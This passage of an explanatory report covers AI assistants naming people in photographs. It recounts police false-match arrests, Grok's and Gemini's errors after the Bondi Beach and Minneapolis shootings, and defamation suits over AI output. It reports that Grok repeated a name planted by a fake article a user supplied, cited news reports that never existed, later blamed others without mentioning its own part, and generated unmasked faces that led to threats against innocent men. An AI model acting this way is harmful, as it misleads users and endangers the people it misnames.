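| Person | Rule or training at the time | What police added to the search result |
|---|---|---|
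| Williams | None in Detroit | A lineup shown to someone who had only watched the video |
| Lipps | None in Fargo, according to her suit | The detective's own comparison of photographs |
| Osorio | Florence policy allowed leads only | Nothing, according to his suit |
| Dillon | FACES training said "investigative tool only" | A lineup shown to a restaurant employee |
| Reid | Officers needed additional evidence | A license photograph that seemed to fit |

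In four of the five cases, police did add something, but each time it was another judgment about how the person looked. An officer who does this may believe he has followed the rule, because the words "only a lead" require more evidence without excluding a second look at the face. Detroit's settlement is better drafted in this respect because it explicitly rules out the lineup.

People also tended to drop the warning as they passed the name along. The Pinellas sheriff says his office taught officers that results are never matches, but the detective in Jacksonville Beach received the result as a "93% match". In Reid's case the software was apparently described as a "credible source". The judges who signed the warrants were furthest from the search and had the least chance of seeing the warning.

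Training can help. An officer in Reno, Nevada, arrested truck driver Jason Killinger after a false match. The officer later took a course on face recognition and said he would not make the same decision again.

These cases show that trained people with a written rule and a legal duty to have probable cause sometimes ignore the rule or satisfy it with evidence that isn't independent. They can't be used to estimate how often the rule fails, because nobody sues over a lead that a detective properly checked and dropped.

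### "This may be wrong"

An assistant that answers "This may be Paul Harker, but I could be wrong" is likewise giving the user a lead with a warning. The warning is true and better than false confidence, and it is enough for many questions. If the assistant is unsure which of two actors appears in a film still, for example, the user can look up the cast.

If the image is a still of an apparent theft, however, the user has one name and no other candidates, and can send the name to a neighborhood group without the caveat that came with it. The group is then in the same position as the judge in Lipps's case, who saw a name and a detective's reasons but, according to Lipps's complaint, no explanation of what a face search can establish.

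A company could answer, as the Pinellas sheriff did, that it told users the result was not an identification and that anyone who treated it as one is to blame. That may be a good legal defense, but it would not have shortened Dillon's time in jail.

A more specific warning would be better. The assistant could say that the name comes only from a resemblance, that other photographs of Harker will not confirm it, and that a work schedule or a receipt might. This would help the user avoid the Fargo detective's mistake. But most users can't ask for fingerprints, phone records or license plate data, as detectives can. A user who wants to check the name will probably search for Harker online and compare his pictures with the still, however carefully the assistant words its doubts.

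## People misnamed after the Bondi Beach and Minneapolis shootings

Within hours of the shootings in Sydney in December 2025 and Minneapolis in January 2026, thousands of people were trying to name strangers in bystanders' footage, and some asked an AI assistant. A detective, by contrast, can take days to check a face search result. Grok added to the confusion both times, though it did not cause all of it.

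On December 14, 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah event on Bondi Beach in Sydney. A video showed Ahmed al Ahmed, a shopkeeper originally from Syria, pulling a gun out of one attacker's hands. He survived with gunshot wounds. Grok, which answers questions publicly on the social network X, told some users that the man who took the gun was Edward Crabtree. It also said a picture of the injured al Ahmed showed a former hostage of Hamas.

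### Edward Crabtree, who does not exist

The name Crabtree came from The Daily, a website that imitated a real Australian news outlet, The Daily Aus. The site published a hospital-bed interview with Crabtree, supposedly a 43-year-old IT professional. According to Net FM's *The sick trick played on the world hours after Bondi shooting*, Crabtree does not exist, and the reporter apparently doesn't either.

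Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, traced how Grok picked up the false name in one exchange. A user asked for the hero's real name, and Grok correctly answered Ahmed. After a second user gave it the text of the fake article, Grok wrote that Crabtree had tackled the gunman, had received a visit from the prime minister and was in line for a bravery medal.

Grok had the right name but replaced it with one from an article that a user supplied, so the mistake did not involve recognizing a face. It then repeated the wrong name to other people. When a user told it about al Ahmed, Grok still named Crabtree as the hero, and it also mentioned Crabtree to someone asking about a children's book.

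*FAKE Site Said IT Professional 'Edward Crabtree' Disarmed Bondi Beach Shooter* (Schenk, 2025), a fact check by Lead Stories, found that someone had registered the site's web address anonymously on the day of the attack. Anyone can look up a registration date, and doing so would have exposed the site. The site's article also dated the Sunday shooting to a Saturday and placed the prime minister at Crabtree's bedside hours before the attack began. EBU Spotlight's *The Bondi Beach terror attack* adds that the reporter's photograph changed each time the page reloaded.

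A new website can carry a true story, so the registration date is only a reason to look for a second source. Schenk found none when he searched Google News for Crabtree's name together with "Bondi". The results were fact checks, stories about al Ahmed and one report on Grok's mistake. By then several reputable pages contained the name, so a program that only counted mentions could have treated the corrections as support.

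Checking details other than the name could also have misled people. DW's *Fake news spreads after Bondi Beach shooting* (2025) quotes a post, viewed more than 80,000 times, that described Crabtree as a father of two who owned a local fruit shop. Those details came from news reports about al Ahmed. A reader who looked them up would have found that they matched the man in the video, even though the name was wrong.

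Assistants other than Grok also repeat planted stories. The OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) describes how a BBC journalist published a blog post full of invented facts, which ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search summaries soon repeated as true.

### A real name on the wrong face

Grok misidentified the injured man as Guy Gilboa-Dalal, who had been taken hostage. IBTimes UK's *Grok Gets Bondi Beach Shooting Wrong* (2025) reproduces the post, which began "Yes" and described the identification as "confirmed by his family and multiple sources including Times of Israel and CNN".

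Hamas abducted Gilboa-Dalal from a music festival in October 2023 and held him for more than 700 days. News outlets could confirm these facts, but they could not have confirmed that he was the man in this picture, because it shows someone else.

Opening the articles to see whether any of them contained this photograph would have caught the error. An article with a different picture of Gilboa-Dalal would support the biography but not the identification. Looking up the age of the websites would not have helped, since both outlets are long established.

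It is unclear how Grok arrived at his name. The "Yes" suggests that a user had proposed it and Grok agreed. A wider malfunction may have contributed. Gizmodo's *Grok Is Glitching and Spewing Misinformation About The Bondi Beach Shooting* (2025) reports that Grok also misidentified famous soccer players that day and answered a question about the software company Oracle with a summary of the shooting. Grok described the video of al Ahmed as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree.

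Grok had cited nonexistent news reports before. After the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was shot in Utah in September 2025, Grok named the suspect as Michael Mallinson, a registered Democrat from Utah, "based on verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News". None of them had reported this, according to a NewsGuard article in the AI Incident Database. The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* (2025) reports that Mallinson was a 77-year-old retired banker in Toronto. A false citation is more dangerous than a guess without a source, because a user who trusts the cited outlets has good reason to believe the answer.

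A rule like Anthropic's, under which Claude does not name people in images, should have prevented the Gilboa-Dalal answer. It might not have prevented the Crabtree answer, because Grok could have given it by summarizing an article.

Grok's answers about al Ahmed gradually improved after users objected, though Information Age found that they still sometimes credited Crabtree. Grok's later replies attributed the mistake to a reporting error or a joke about a fictional character, and left out Grok's own part in spreading the name. xAI gave journalists no explanation. It sent the automatic message "Legacy Media Lies" in reply to questions from AFP, the French news agency, and several other outlets.

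A later correction doesn't reach everyone who saw the original post. CBS News counted ten posts in which Grok misidentified the suspect in Charlie Kirk's killing. By the time Grok acknowledged the error, the wrong man's name and face were already circulating.

### The men accused of being the gunmen

Social media users, not Grok, accused innocent men of carrying out the Bondi attack.

The police identified the Bondi Beach attackers as Sajid Akram, 50, and his son Naveed, 24. People searched Facebook for the son's name and found another Naveed Akram, a 30-year-old who ran a business in Sydney. They shared a picture of him in a green Pakistan cricket jersey, claiming he was the gunman. The Sydney Morning Herald's *Fake hero, wrong suspect* (2025) reports that CBS News picked up the claim.

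A Sydney man falsely identified as the Bondi Beach gunman received death threats, according to L'Orient Today's *'Terrified' Sydney man misidentified as Bondi shooter* (2025). In The Independent's *Pakistani-origin man speaks out after being falsely identified as Bondi Beach gunman*, he says he was too scared to go out for groceries. He reported the posts that misidentified him to the police, who told him to disable his social media accounts. He then made a video asking people to stop.

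The name was correct in this case, but people wrongly assumed that only one man had it. The two men did not look much alike and were six years apart in age. The video itself was evidence that they were different people, since the surviving gunman was in hospital with critical injuries and could not have been recording appeals to the public.

Users also posted pictures of a writer who had nothing to do with the attack, and accused him under the false name Khaled al-Nablusi. In *False claims misidentify men as Bondi Beach shooters* (2025), Wise, Atkinson and colleagues found that somebody had taken photographs of him from an online magazine and added a beard. Earlier posts had used pictures of the same man, under another false name, to accuse him of a shooting at a US Army base in August 2025. Other users claimed that the younger gunman was an Israeli named David Cohen, and cited a fake Facebook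 profile with a misspelled "Add friend" button.

### The masked agent in Minneapolis

On January 7, 2026, a US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent shot and killed Renee Good, a 37-year-old woman, in her car in Minneapolis. Bystanders filmed the shooting, but the agent wore a mask over the lower half of his face, and no footage showed him without it.

Users on X uploaded stills and asked Grok to remove the ICE agent's mask, and Grok produced realistic pictures of a man's bare face. *Photos Of Unmasked ICE Agent Involved In Renee Nicole Good Shooting* (Duke, 2026) describes one user who acknowledged in a caption that Grok had made the image. Another user posted a similar picture as a photograph of the killer and asked, "Has anyone seen this guy?" RTÉ's *AI deepfakes of Minnesota shooter and victim appear online* describes a post, viewed more than 1.3 million times, that showed the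 generated face with the words "We need his name".

By that night the name Steve Grove was circulating with the picture. It led to attacks on two men with no connection to the shooting. One was Steven Grove, who owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri. He told reporters that he had never been to Minnesota, did not work for ICE, never went by "Steve" and had 20 inches of hair. Accusations filled his Facebook pages, and he and his family received threats. Meta, which owns Facebook, removed his personal account and quickly rejected his appeal, according to *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026).

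The other was the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, the main newspaper in Minneapolis. One post about him proposed finding his address.

The name's origin is uncertain. According to Hillis (2026), in *False Identification of ICE Shooter as “Steve Grove” Targets Unrelated Individuals*, the disinformation researcher Renée DiResta thinks users probably put the generated face through an image search that returned the name. Tuquero found that the gun shop owner resembles the generated face, which fits this explanation. Cooper and Farid (2026), in *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable for Biometric Identification*, state the explanation as fact. But the report they cite, NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026), described the name's origin as unclear, as did the news agency AP (2026).

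Another assistant, Gemini, added to the confusion. When a journalist asked about one of the generated pictures, Gemini described it as "likely a real photograph", according to Gizmodo's *Stop Using AI to Unmask the ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good* (2026). Gemini can detect an invisible watermark in pictures made with Google's tools, but this picture was not made with them. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact began putting claims to the main chatbots in February 2026 and recorded 39 major errors in five months. For example, most of the chatbots it asked accepted an AI-generated picture of an aircraft window as real.

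People misidentified Good too. Some shared a photograph of another student from a university's 2020 Facebook post about a poetry prize Good had won. Good's photograph was the third in the post. The other student's was the first, and its caption gave her name, so reading it would have prevented the mistake.

### Why a match with a generated face proves nothing

To remove a mask from a picture, an image model has to generate a plausible nose, mouth and jaw to match the visible eyes. The result depends on the visible part of the picture, what the model has learned about other people's faces, and chance, none of which shows what is under the mask.

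A model can guess something about a masked man's jaw from his eyes and forehead, which suggest his age and sex. But that information was already in the masked picture, so the generated half of his face adds no new evidence about him unless the model recognizes him and fills in his face from memory.

Emily Cooper and Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, tested how closely faces restored by AI match the real ones. They cut off the lower half of 400 portraits and had ChatGPT and Gemini restore them all, and Grok restore 80. They also had ChatGPT and Gemini remove real masks from photographs of US senators taken during the Covid pandemic. Face recognition software then compared the results with real pictures of the same people, rating their similarity from −1 to 1.

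| Faces compared | Average similarity score |
|---|---|
| Two photographs of the same person | 0.71 |
| Original portrait and Gemini's restoration | 0.52 |
| Original portrait and Grok's restoration | 0.51 |
| Original portrait and ChatGPT's restoration | 0.34 |
| Senator's portrait and ChatGPT's mask removal | 0.41 |
| Senator's portrait and Gemini's mask removal | 0.38 |
| Two celebrities who look alike | 0.15 |
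| Two strangers of the same sex and race | 0.04 |

The restored faces are much closer to the right person than a lookalike is, but this is limited support for using them. The restored portraits started from the top half of the same photograph they were later compared with, in the same pose and light. The results for the senators are a better guide to the Minneapolis case because the software compared them with separate pictures.

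Even a score of 0.38 would be of little use in a large face search. The strangers' scores had a standard deviation of 0.08, so 0.38 is 4.25 standard deviations above their average. If those scores follow a bell curve, about 1 stranger in 90,000 would score higher. In a gallery of 10 million people of the same sex and race, more than 100 strangers would typically rank above the right man. This is a rough estimate, since the highest scores may not follow the curve, but it suggests why such a search could easily return the wrong person, such as a gun shop owner in Missouri.

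The model also generates a different face each time. When Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT unmask one senator 100 times, the scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. If someone keeps generating faces until one looks like their suspect, the resemblance is not evidence that they have the right person.

Grok made up the jaw in its picture, so a match with Steven Grove's jaw is no evidence that he is the man in the masked still. Any likeness around the eyes is already visible in the still, and it is weak evidence because many men would share it. The generated picture is also worse in practice because it removes the mask, which at least reminds people how much of the face they cannot see.

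A generated face can also make people doubt a correct identification. After Kirk's killing, users "enhanced" the security pictures the FBI had released. When the police arrested Tyler Robinson, some people thought they had the wrong man because his mugshot did not resemble the enhanced pictures. In August 2026, people again shared apparently AI-altered pictures of a suspect, this time a man whom officials had named as the gunman at an Idaho restaurant (Tuquero, 2026, *Alleged images of In-N-Out gunman Chad Williams have signs of AI manipulation*).

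Company rules about naming people may not cover requests to remove a mask from a photo, because the user isn't asking for a name. An assistant would need a separate rule against inventing the hidden part of a real, unidentified person's face.

### Why the first hours are the worst

Indicator, a publication about online deception, estimates that al Ahmed disarmed the gunman at about 6:45 p.m. and that the footage was on X an hour later. The television network 7News had identified him by about 11 p.m. For roughly three hours, people could watch the video but had no reliable name for the man in it.

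People badly wanted to know who the bystander was. More than 11% of the corrections that users proposed that day through Community Notes, X's fact-checking system, were about al Ahmed. Many people also did not want the hero to be a Muslim immigrant. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, at first wrongly told journalists that the bystander was Jewish.

A false name that appears in such a gap quickly seems to have many sources. Suppose a name starts with a 50% chance of being right, and one report from an unknown source raises that to 80%. Five independent reports of that quality would raise it to 99.9%, but five copies of one report leave it at 80%. An assistant that counts copies as independent reports becomes almost certain of the name when it should be only 80% sure, and its answer becomes another copy.

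Agreement on every detail can be a sign that reports were copied. Genuine reports about al Ahmed differed slightly, as happens when journalists ask different people. They gave his age as 43 or 44 and described his business as a fruit shop or a tobacco shop.

Still, a shortage of sources does not fully excuse Grok's error. Information Age dates Grok's first answer naming Crabtree to early Monday morning, after 7News had named al Ahmed.

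### What would justify an early name

Waiting to name someone also has drawbacks. While al Ahmed's name was missing or in dispute, an invented man got credit for what he had done. Once people knew who he was, they donated more than $1.6 million to him. With a correct name, users also have something better to share than a rumor, and volunteers who write corrections have a source to cite.

The evidence for al Ahmed's name soon became very strong, and none of it depended on comparing faces. His family told 7News that he was in hospital with bullet wounds to his arm and hand. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, named him at a press conference. The premier of New South Wales visited him in hospital and posted a photograph. When 7News reported the name, an assistant could reasonably have passed it on, crediting the network. After Burke spoke, it could have given the name without that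 credit.

Naming an attacker should require more evidence, because a mistake can lead to death threats. A police statement can support the name, but the case of the two Naveed Akrams shows that it isn't enough to link that name to a photograph or Facebook profile. For that, an assistant would also need a picture released by the police, or other details that rule out a namesake.

Journalists in Minneapolis identified the agent without seeing his face or getting official confirmation of his name. The homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, mentioned that a car had dragged the same agent the previous June. A spokesperson confirmed which incident she meant, and court documents from that case named the injured officer as Jonathan Ross. AP and other news organizations published the name the day after the shooting. Unlike a face search on an AI-generated picture, each of these steps can be checked.

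The department said naming him was reckless and told the *Star Tribune* to delete its story. Editors had to weigh the risk of naming him against the public's interest in knowing who had killed Good. An assistant doesn't need to make that decision first, because it can wait until established news organizations have published a name and then cite them.

It can correct a false name sooner than that. On the first night, an assistant could have told users that no footage showed the agent's face, so the picture they were sharing was not a photograph of him. That would have removed the main reason to suspect Steven Grove without accusing anyone else. It would not have persuaded everyone, since Hillis reports that people kept accusing the *Star Tribune* of a cover-up even after reliable outlets had named Ross.

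## Defamation law and the wrong name under a photograph

If strangers accuse someone because of a photograph, that person can sue for defamation, at least in principle. Two false identifications spread within days of the Boston Marathon bombing on April 15, 2013, and only one went to court.

Three days after the bombing, the FBI released pictures of two suspects without names. Twitter and Reddit users decided that one of them looked like Sunil Tripathi, a 22-year-old student who had been missing from Providence, Rhode Island, for a month. Thousands of people repeated his name overnight, and some claimed that police had read it out over the radio. By morning, the names of the real suspects, Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, were public. Tripathi's family had received so much abuse that they took down the Facebook page they were using to look for him. His body was found in a river on April 23,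 and he had probably died before anyone accused him.

His family had almost no legal remedy. American law generally doesn't allow suits for defaming the dead, and Section 230, a federal statute, protects websites from most suits over what their users post.

The *New York Post* made the other mistake. On April 18 it ran a front-page photograph of two spectators with the words "BAG MEN" and a line stating that federal agents were looking for them. They were Salaheddin Barhoum, a high school student, and Yassine Zaimi, who was 24. Neither had anything to do with the bombing, and they sued. The newspaper argued that investigators had circulated the picture and that it had never called the two men suspects.

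In 2014 the court let the case go ahead, according to Insurance Journal's *NY Post Loses Bid to Throw Out Boston Marathon Bombing Defamation Suit*. The judge held that a reasonable reader could take the front page to mean that the men were the bombers, or that investigators thought so. The *Post* settled later that year on confidential terms, so no jury decided whether it was liable.

The front page identified the men by showing their faces, without naming them, and the accusation was in the headline. With an assistant, the accusation is usually implied by the picture the user uploads, which shows an apparent crime, and the assistant identifies the person by adding a name.

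### What a claimant has to prove in the United States

Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. (Libel is the written kind.) The details vary between states, but a claimant generally has to prove that:

- the statement is false, and is the kind that would lower her in other people's eyes;
- readers would understand it to be about her;
- somebody other than her received it, which lawyers call publication;
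- the publisher was at fault;
- it harmed her, though many states presume harm when the accusation is a serious crime.

How much fault a defamation claimant must prove depends on who she is. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), an Alabama official sued over small errors in a civil rights advertisement. The Supreme Court held that public officials must prove "actual malice", and it later extended the rule to public figures. Actual malice means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, whether or not it bore the claimant any ill will. The claimant must prove this by clear and convincing evidence.

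Private people can win defamation suits more easily than public figures. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), a magazine had falsely called a Chicago lawyer a communist and printed his photograph. The Supreme Court reasoned that private people have not sought public attention and have fewer chances to respond. States may therefore let them win by proving a lower level of fault, and most chose negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. But states may not drop the fault requirement. When the subject is of public concern, a private claimant who proves only negligence can recover damages only for harm she shows.

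An accusation that makes a person famous does not by itself make him a public figure, because the Supreme Court held in 1979 that publishers cannot create their own defense that way. But a private person who talks to reporters may become one. Richard Jewell, a security guard, found a bomb at the 1996 Olympics in Atlanta and gave interviews about it. Newspapers then reported that the FBI suspected him, though he was innocent. A Georgia court later treated him as a public figure, partly because of those interviews.

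### English mistaken-identity cases

English law traditionally did not require fault. In 1908 a newspaper printed a comic sketch about Artemus Jones, a churchwarden from Peckham who was in Dieppe with a woman who was not his wife. The newspaper said the character was invented. A barrister called Artemus Jones, who was not a churchwarden and did not live in Peckham, sued. His friends testified that they had thought the article was about him, and he won £1,750. The House of Lords upheld the award in *Hulton v Jones* (1910) because liability depended on what readers would reasonably understand, not on what the newspaper meant.

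In *Newstead v London Express* (1940), the newspaper had reported that Harold Newstead, a 30-year-old man from Camberwell, was a bigamist. This was true of a barman by that name, but not of a hairdresser with the same name who was about the same age and also lived in Camberwell. The jury awarded the hairdresser a farthing (a quarter of a penny), and the Court of Appeal held that a true statement about one man can defame another.

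AI systems make the same kind of mistake. *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes *Battle v. Microsoft* as a case in which AI merged documents about two people with similar names. Jeffery Battle, who teaches about aerospace, sued because Microsoft's search engine had confused him with Jeffrey Leon Battle, who went to prison for conspiring to wage war against the United States. A judge sent the dispute to arbitration in 2024, so no court has ruled on whether Microsoft was liable.

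In the 2001 English case *O'Shea v MGN*, a newspaper had carried an advertisement for a pornographic website, with a picture of a model who closely resembled Ms O'Shea. The judge accepted that people who knew her could reasonably think she was the model, and that she would win under the older cases. He still ruled against her, because a newspaper cannot check whether everyone it pictures looks like somebody else, and strict liability would restrict free expression too much. That reasoning would be less help to a company whose AI assistant named the wrong woman, because the assistant would have identified her by name, which the newspaper did not do to O'Shea.

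Since 2014 claimants in England and Wales have also had to show that a statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. The UK Supreme Court held in *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019) that serious harm depends on the statement's actual effects as well as the meaning of the words. A man in Newstead's position today might fail this test if his customers all knew he was not the bigamist.

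### One answer under two pictures

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a woman blowing out birthday candles, and an assistant wrongly replies, "This is Jane Roe." The statement is false, it is about Roe, and the user has received it. But it doesn't harm Roe's reputation, so it isn't defamatory and her claim fails, however careless the assistant's developer was.

If the picture instead shows a woman slipping a bottle of perfume into her coat in a shop, the assistant's same four-word answer means that Jane Roe is a shoplifter. Courts read words in context, which here includes the picture. If the user asked, "Who is this thief?", the meaning is even plainer.

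Roe would still have to show that the answer referred to her and not to another Jane Roe, which would be easier if the assistant added that she is a nurse in Leeds. She could prove publication if at least one other person saw the answer. In the United States she would also need to prove fault, which is difficult when software wrote the sentence. In England she would need to prove serious harm. The answer probably wouldn't cause serious harm if one stranger read it and forgot it, but it might if her employer read it.

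The claim is harder to make if the woman is Roe but had already paid for the perfume. "This is Jane Roe" is literally true, and only the implication that she stole it is false. Many American courts accept claims for defamation by implication, as the judge in the *Post* case was prepared to do. Some also require evidence that the publisher intended or endorsed the implication, which would be hard to show for an assistant that was only asked for a name.

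### A photograph beside another man's story

Dave Fanning, a broadcaster at Ireland's RTÉ, sued for defamation after Microsoft's MSN site published his photograph in October 2023 under the headline "Prominent Irish broadcaster faces trial over alleged sexual misconduct" (The Irish Times, *RTÉ's Dave Fanning initiates defamation case*, 2024). The headline referred to a different man, whom a court later acquitted. RTÉ reports that the article said legal restrictions prevented it from naming the broadcaster, so readers had only Fanning's photograph to go by.

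The article came from BNN, a news site based in Hong Kong. The Journal reported that Fanning's lawyers suspected an AI program for aggregating stories had added his picture by mistake. If so, no person may have chosen to put his face beside that headline. The article was gone the next day. Fanning sued BNN and Microsoft. The latest reports date from January 2024, when his lawyers asked for permission to serve the papers on BNN in Hong Kong.

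An English court ruled in July 2026 on the same kind of mistake made by human editors. In June 2023 the *Daily Mail* and its app ran versions of the headline "Labour repays £100,000 to sex pest donor" above two photographs of Dale Vince, a businessman and another Labour donor. The article explained that the donor in the headline was someone else. The *Mail* replaced the pictures in the app after 47 minutes but could not change the printed newspaper.

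Vince lost his libel claim. Under *Charleston v News Group* (1995), an English court has to consider what an article means as a whole, and both sides agreed that anyone who read all of this one would know Vince was not the man accused. While waiting for the libel ruling, he also sued under data protection law, which requires companies to handle personal information fairly, and he won that claim on appeal. In *Dale Vince v. Associated Newspapers Limited*, Vos (2026) held that the headline and pictures would have misled many casual readers. The amount of damages is still to be decided. Neither side's lawyers could find an earlier case in Britain or Europe in which such a claim had succeeded against a newspaper.

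In *Vince v Associated Newspapers* (2026), the lawyer Sean Sutherland objects that the ruling makes the law less certain and lets people get around the limits of defamation law, which courts developed gradually to protect free expression. The ruling may apply narrowly, since Vos relied on the British press's own code of practice, which tells editors to take care not to publish misleading images. AI companies have not signed that code.

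For an assistant, the two rules could lead to different results. If it wrote "This looks like Jane Roe" and then explained that the picture does not establish a theft, a libel court would read both sentences together, but Vince would argue that many people stop at the first one.

### Suits over what AI systems wrote

By June 2026, The Volokh Conspiracy had counted nine defamation claims in American courts over AI output. None of the AI suits below involved an assistant that gave the wrong name for a face, but they raise the same questions such a case would.

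| Claimant and defendant | What the AI falsely stated | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Walters v. OpenAI | A lawsuit accused him of embezzlement | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google | The state attorney general had sued it | Returned to state court in January 2026 |
| Robby Starbuck v. Meta | He took part in the 2021 Capitol riot | Settled in August 2025 |
| Robby Starbuck v. Google | He had committed sexual assault and other crimes | Judge refused to dismiss in July 2026 |
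| James Keene v. Google | He was serving life for three murders | Amended complaint in October 2026 |

Walters, a radio host and gun rights advocate, brought the first of these cases to reach a judgment. A journalist named Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, recounts that ChatGPT failed several times and then invented an account in which Walters was accused of embezzlement. Riehl realized within 90 minutes that this was false.

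The judge gave three independent reasons for ruling against Walters, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault under the standard for public figures, or even under the negligence standard. He also could not recover damages because he had admitted that he had lost nothing.

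Wolf River, a solar company in Minnesota, has a stronger case on each of these points. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that customers told the company they had canceled contracts after Google searches turned up a claim that it had settled a lawsuit by the state attorney general over deceptive sales. There had been no such lawsuit. One canceled contract was worth $150,000. Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, cited sources for the claim, but the company alleges that none of them contained it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes the case as considerably stronger than earlier ones because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and has evidence of financial loss. The January ruling decided only which court will hear the case.

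Robert Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google over 22 statements from August to October 2025. In Adams (2026), *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a Delaware judge let the whole suit proceed. Delaware lets a suit go forward if success is merely possible, so the ruling does not mean he will win.

Keene's case may involve mistaken identity. He is a former FBI operative who befriended a suspected serial killer, Larry Hall, in prison to get a confession, a story told in the television series *Black Bird*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene alleges that an AI Overview described him as serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina. That description fits Hall, so Google's AI may have attributed Hall's sentence to Keene because articles mention them together.

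### Whether a warning defeats the claim

Companies argue that people who have seen the words "AI can make mistakes" do not take an answer as fact. Google made this argument in Keene's case, according to *Google* (Mealey's, 2026), and OpenAI used it successfully against Walters. Georgia's test, quoted in *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (Loeb & Loeb, 2025), is whether readers could reasonably understand a statement "as describing actual facts about the plaintiff".

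Riehl was unusually well prepared to doubt ChatGPT's answer, though. He sat on the foundation's board, knew that ChatGPT invents things and had seen several of OpenAI's disclaimers. He also knew that the lawsuit was filed after the model's training data ended, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog. A shopkeeper who asks an assistant to identify a woman on his security camera has none of those advantages. If the assistant names her as Jane Roe, he can look up a photograph of Jane Roe, but people are poor at comparing strangers' faces.

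Other judges have been less willing to accept the argument. Adams would not assume that people who read about Starbuck had seen a disclaimer, or presume what it said. She also noted that the Georgia judge ruled only after both sides had gathered evidence, and that Delaware does not require proof that a reader believed the statement. The judge in Keene's case treated the disclaimer as a disputed fact.

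In 2026, a Munich court heard a case over Google's AI Overviews, which had linked companies to an alleged fraud scheme. The court rejected Google's defense that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges said the overview was a self-contained statement and gave readers no sign that it was unreliable, as Connor reported for DW. Google is appealing (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling*).

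A standard warning on every answer does little to protect the person named. If an assistant gets 95 names right out of 100, the same warning appears beside all 100, so it doesn't help the user tell which five are wrong. A newspaper could not escape liability by printing on every page that some of its stories may be false.

A warning about the particular answer deserves more weight, because a reasonable reader has much less reason to treat the name as fact if the assistant writes that it is guessing from a vague resemblance. But "this may be Jane Roe" can still be defamatory under a picture of a theft. English courts distinguish between an accusation of guilt, a claim that there are reasonable grounds for suspicion, and a claim that there are grounds to investigate. All three can damage a reputation, though the last is the mildest. In the *Post* case, one of the meanings the judge allowed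 was that investigators suspected the two men.

### Fault when nobody wrote the sentence

Nobody at OpenAI wrote the sentence about Walters or read it before Riehl did, so if actual malice requires knowing that a statement is false, it is hard to say who had that knowledge.

The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) points out that the state of mind that counts is the company's, not the AI's. More specifically, Adams explains that a public figure must eventually prove actual malice in the people at the company who were responsible for the publication. A newspaper has a reporter and an editor for each story, but the people responsible for an AI answer could be the engineers who trained the model, the managers who released it or the staff who handle complaints. Adams left the matter open until there is more evidence.

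Starbuck's evidence so far comes partly from the chatbot's own output. He alleges that Google's AI admitted it was engineered to be biased against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google answered that he cannot call the system a habitual liar and also rely on its confessions. Adams accepted both allegations for now because she could not rule them out without evidence. At trial, the chatbot's statements should count for little unless Google's records support them, because a chatbot can invent a user count or a motive as easily as a criminal record.

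Negligence is a more promising route for private people, because the court examines how a company designed and tested its product. Walters argued that a careful company would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. The judge thought this standard would make OpenAI liable just for operating ChatGPT. Gibson Dunn, which defended OpenAI, says the company led the industry in reducing false answers and took great care to warn users about the rest.

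Both arguments have force, but naming faces is narrower than answering questions in general. A company could offer a chatbot without letting it name strangers in pictures of apparent crimes. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude refuses to name people in images, and OpenAI trained several models to refuse. A claimant could use those refusals as evidence that a safer design was available and affordable. She could also ask whether the company had tested how often its assistant gives a lookalike's name. If it had, and had released the feature despite poor results, she would find it much easier than Walters did to prove that the company failed to take care.

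The company could reply that refusing disadvantages users, especially blind ones, and that a rival's caution does not set the legal standard. This is a fair answer for a celebrity on a red carpet, but it is less persuasive for an unknown woman in a shop, because the assistant is unlikely to identify her correctly and would accuse someone else of a crime if it got the name wrong.

### Whether Section 230 protects an assistant

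Under Section 230, enacted in 1996, no one who runs or uses an online service is treated as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. The statute does not protect a company for content that it creates or develops, even in part.

Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that AI output gets no protection, because the company's own system composes it. Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar at a 2023 hearing. Goldberg, an expert on injury law, agrees in Volokh's post *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"* that AI companies are much more exposed to defamation suits than traditional platforms, but he expects milder consequences than Volokh does. The companies have not pressed this defense hard. OpenAI did not rely on it against Walters, and Google did not include it among its three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's case.

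The best argument for protection is that AI systems often repeat what others have written. An assistant that quotes a caption from a news site and links to it has done roughly what a search engine does. But an assistant that looks at an uncaptioned picture and writes "Jane Roe" is not passing on anyone else's information, because nobody had put that name with that picture. Wolf River similarly alleges that the sources Google cited did not contain the claim.

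An intermediate case is a user who asks, "Is this Jane Roe?" and gets the answer "Yes." The user provided the name, but the assistant confirmed it. Courts would have to decide whether that confirmation is new content. It probably is, because the user did not know the answer before asking.

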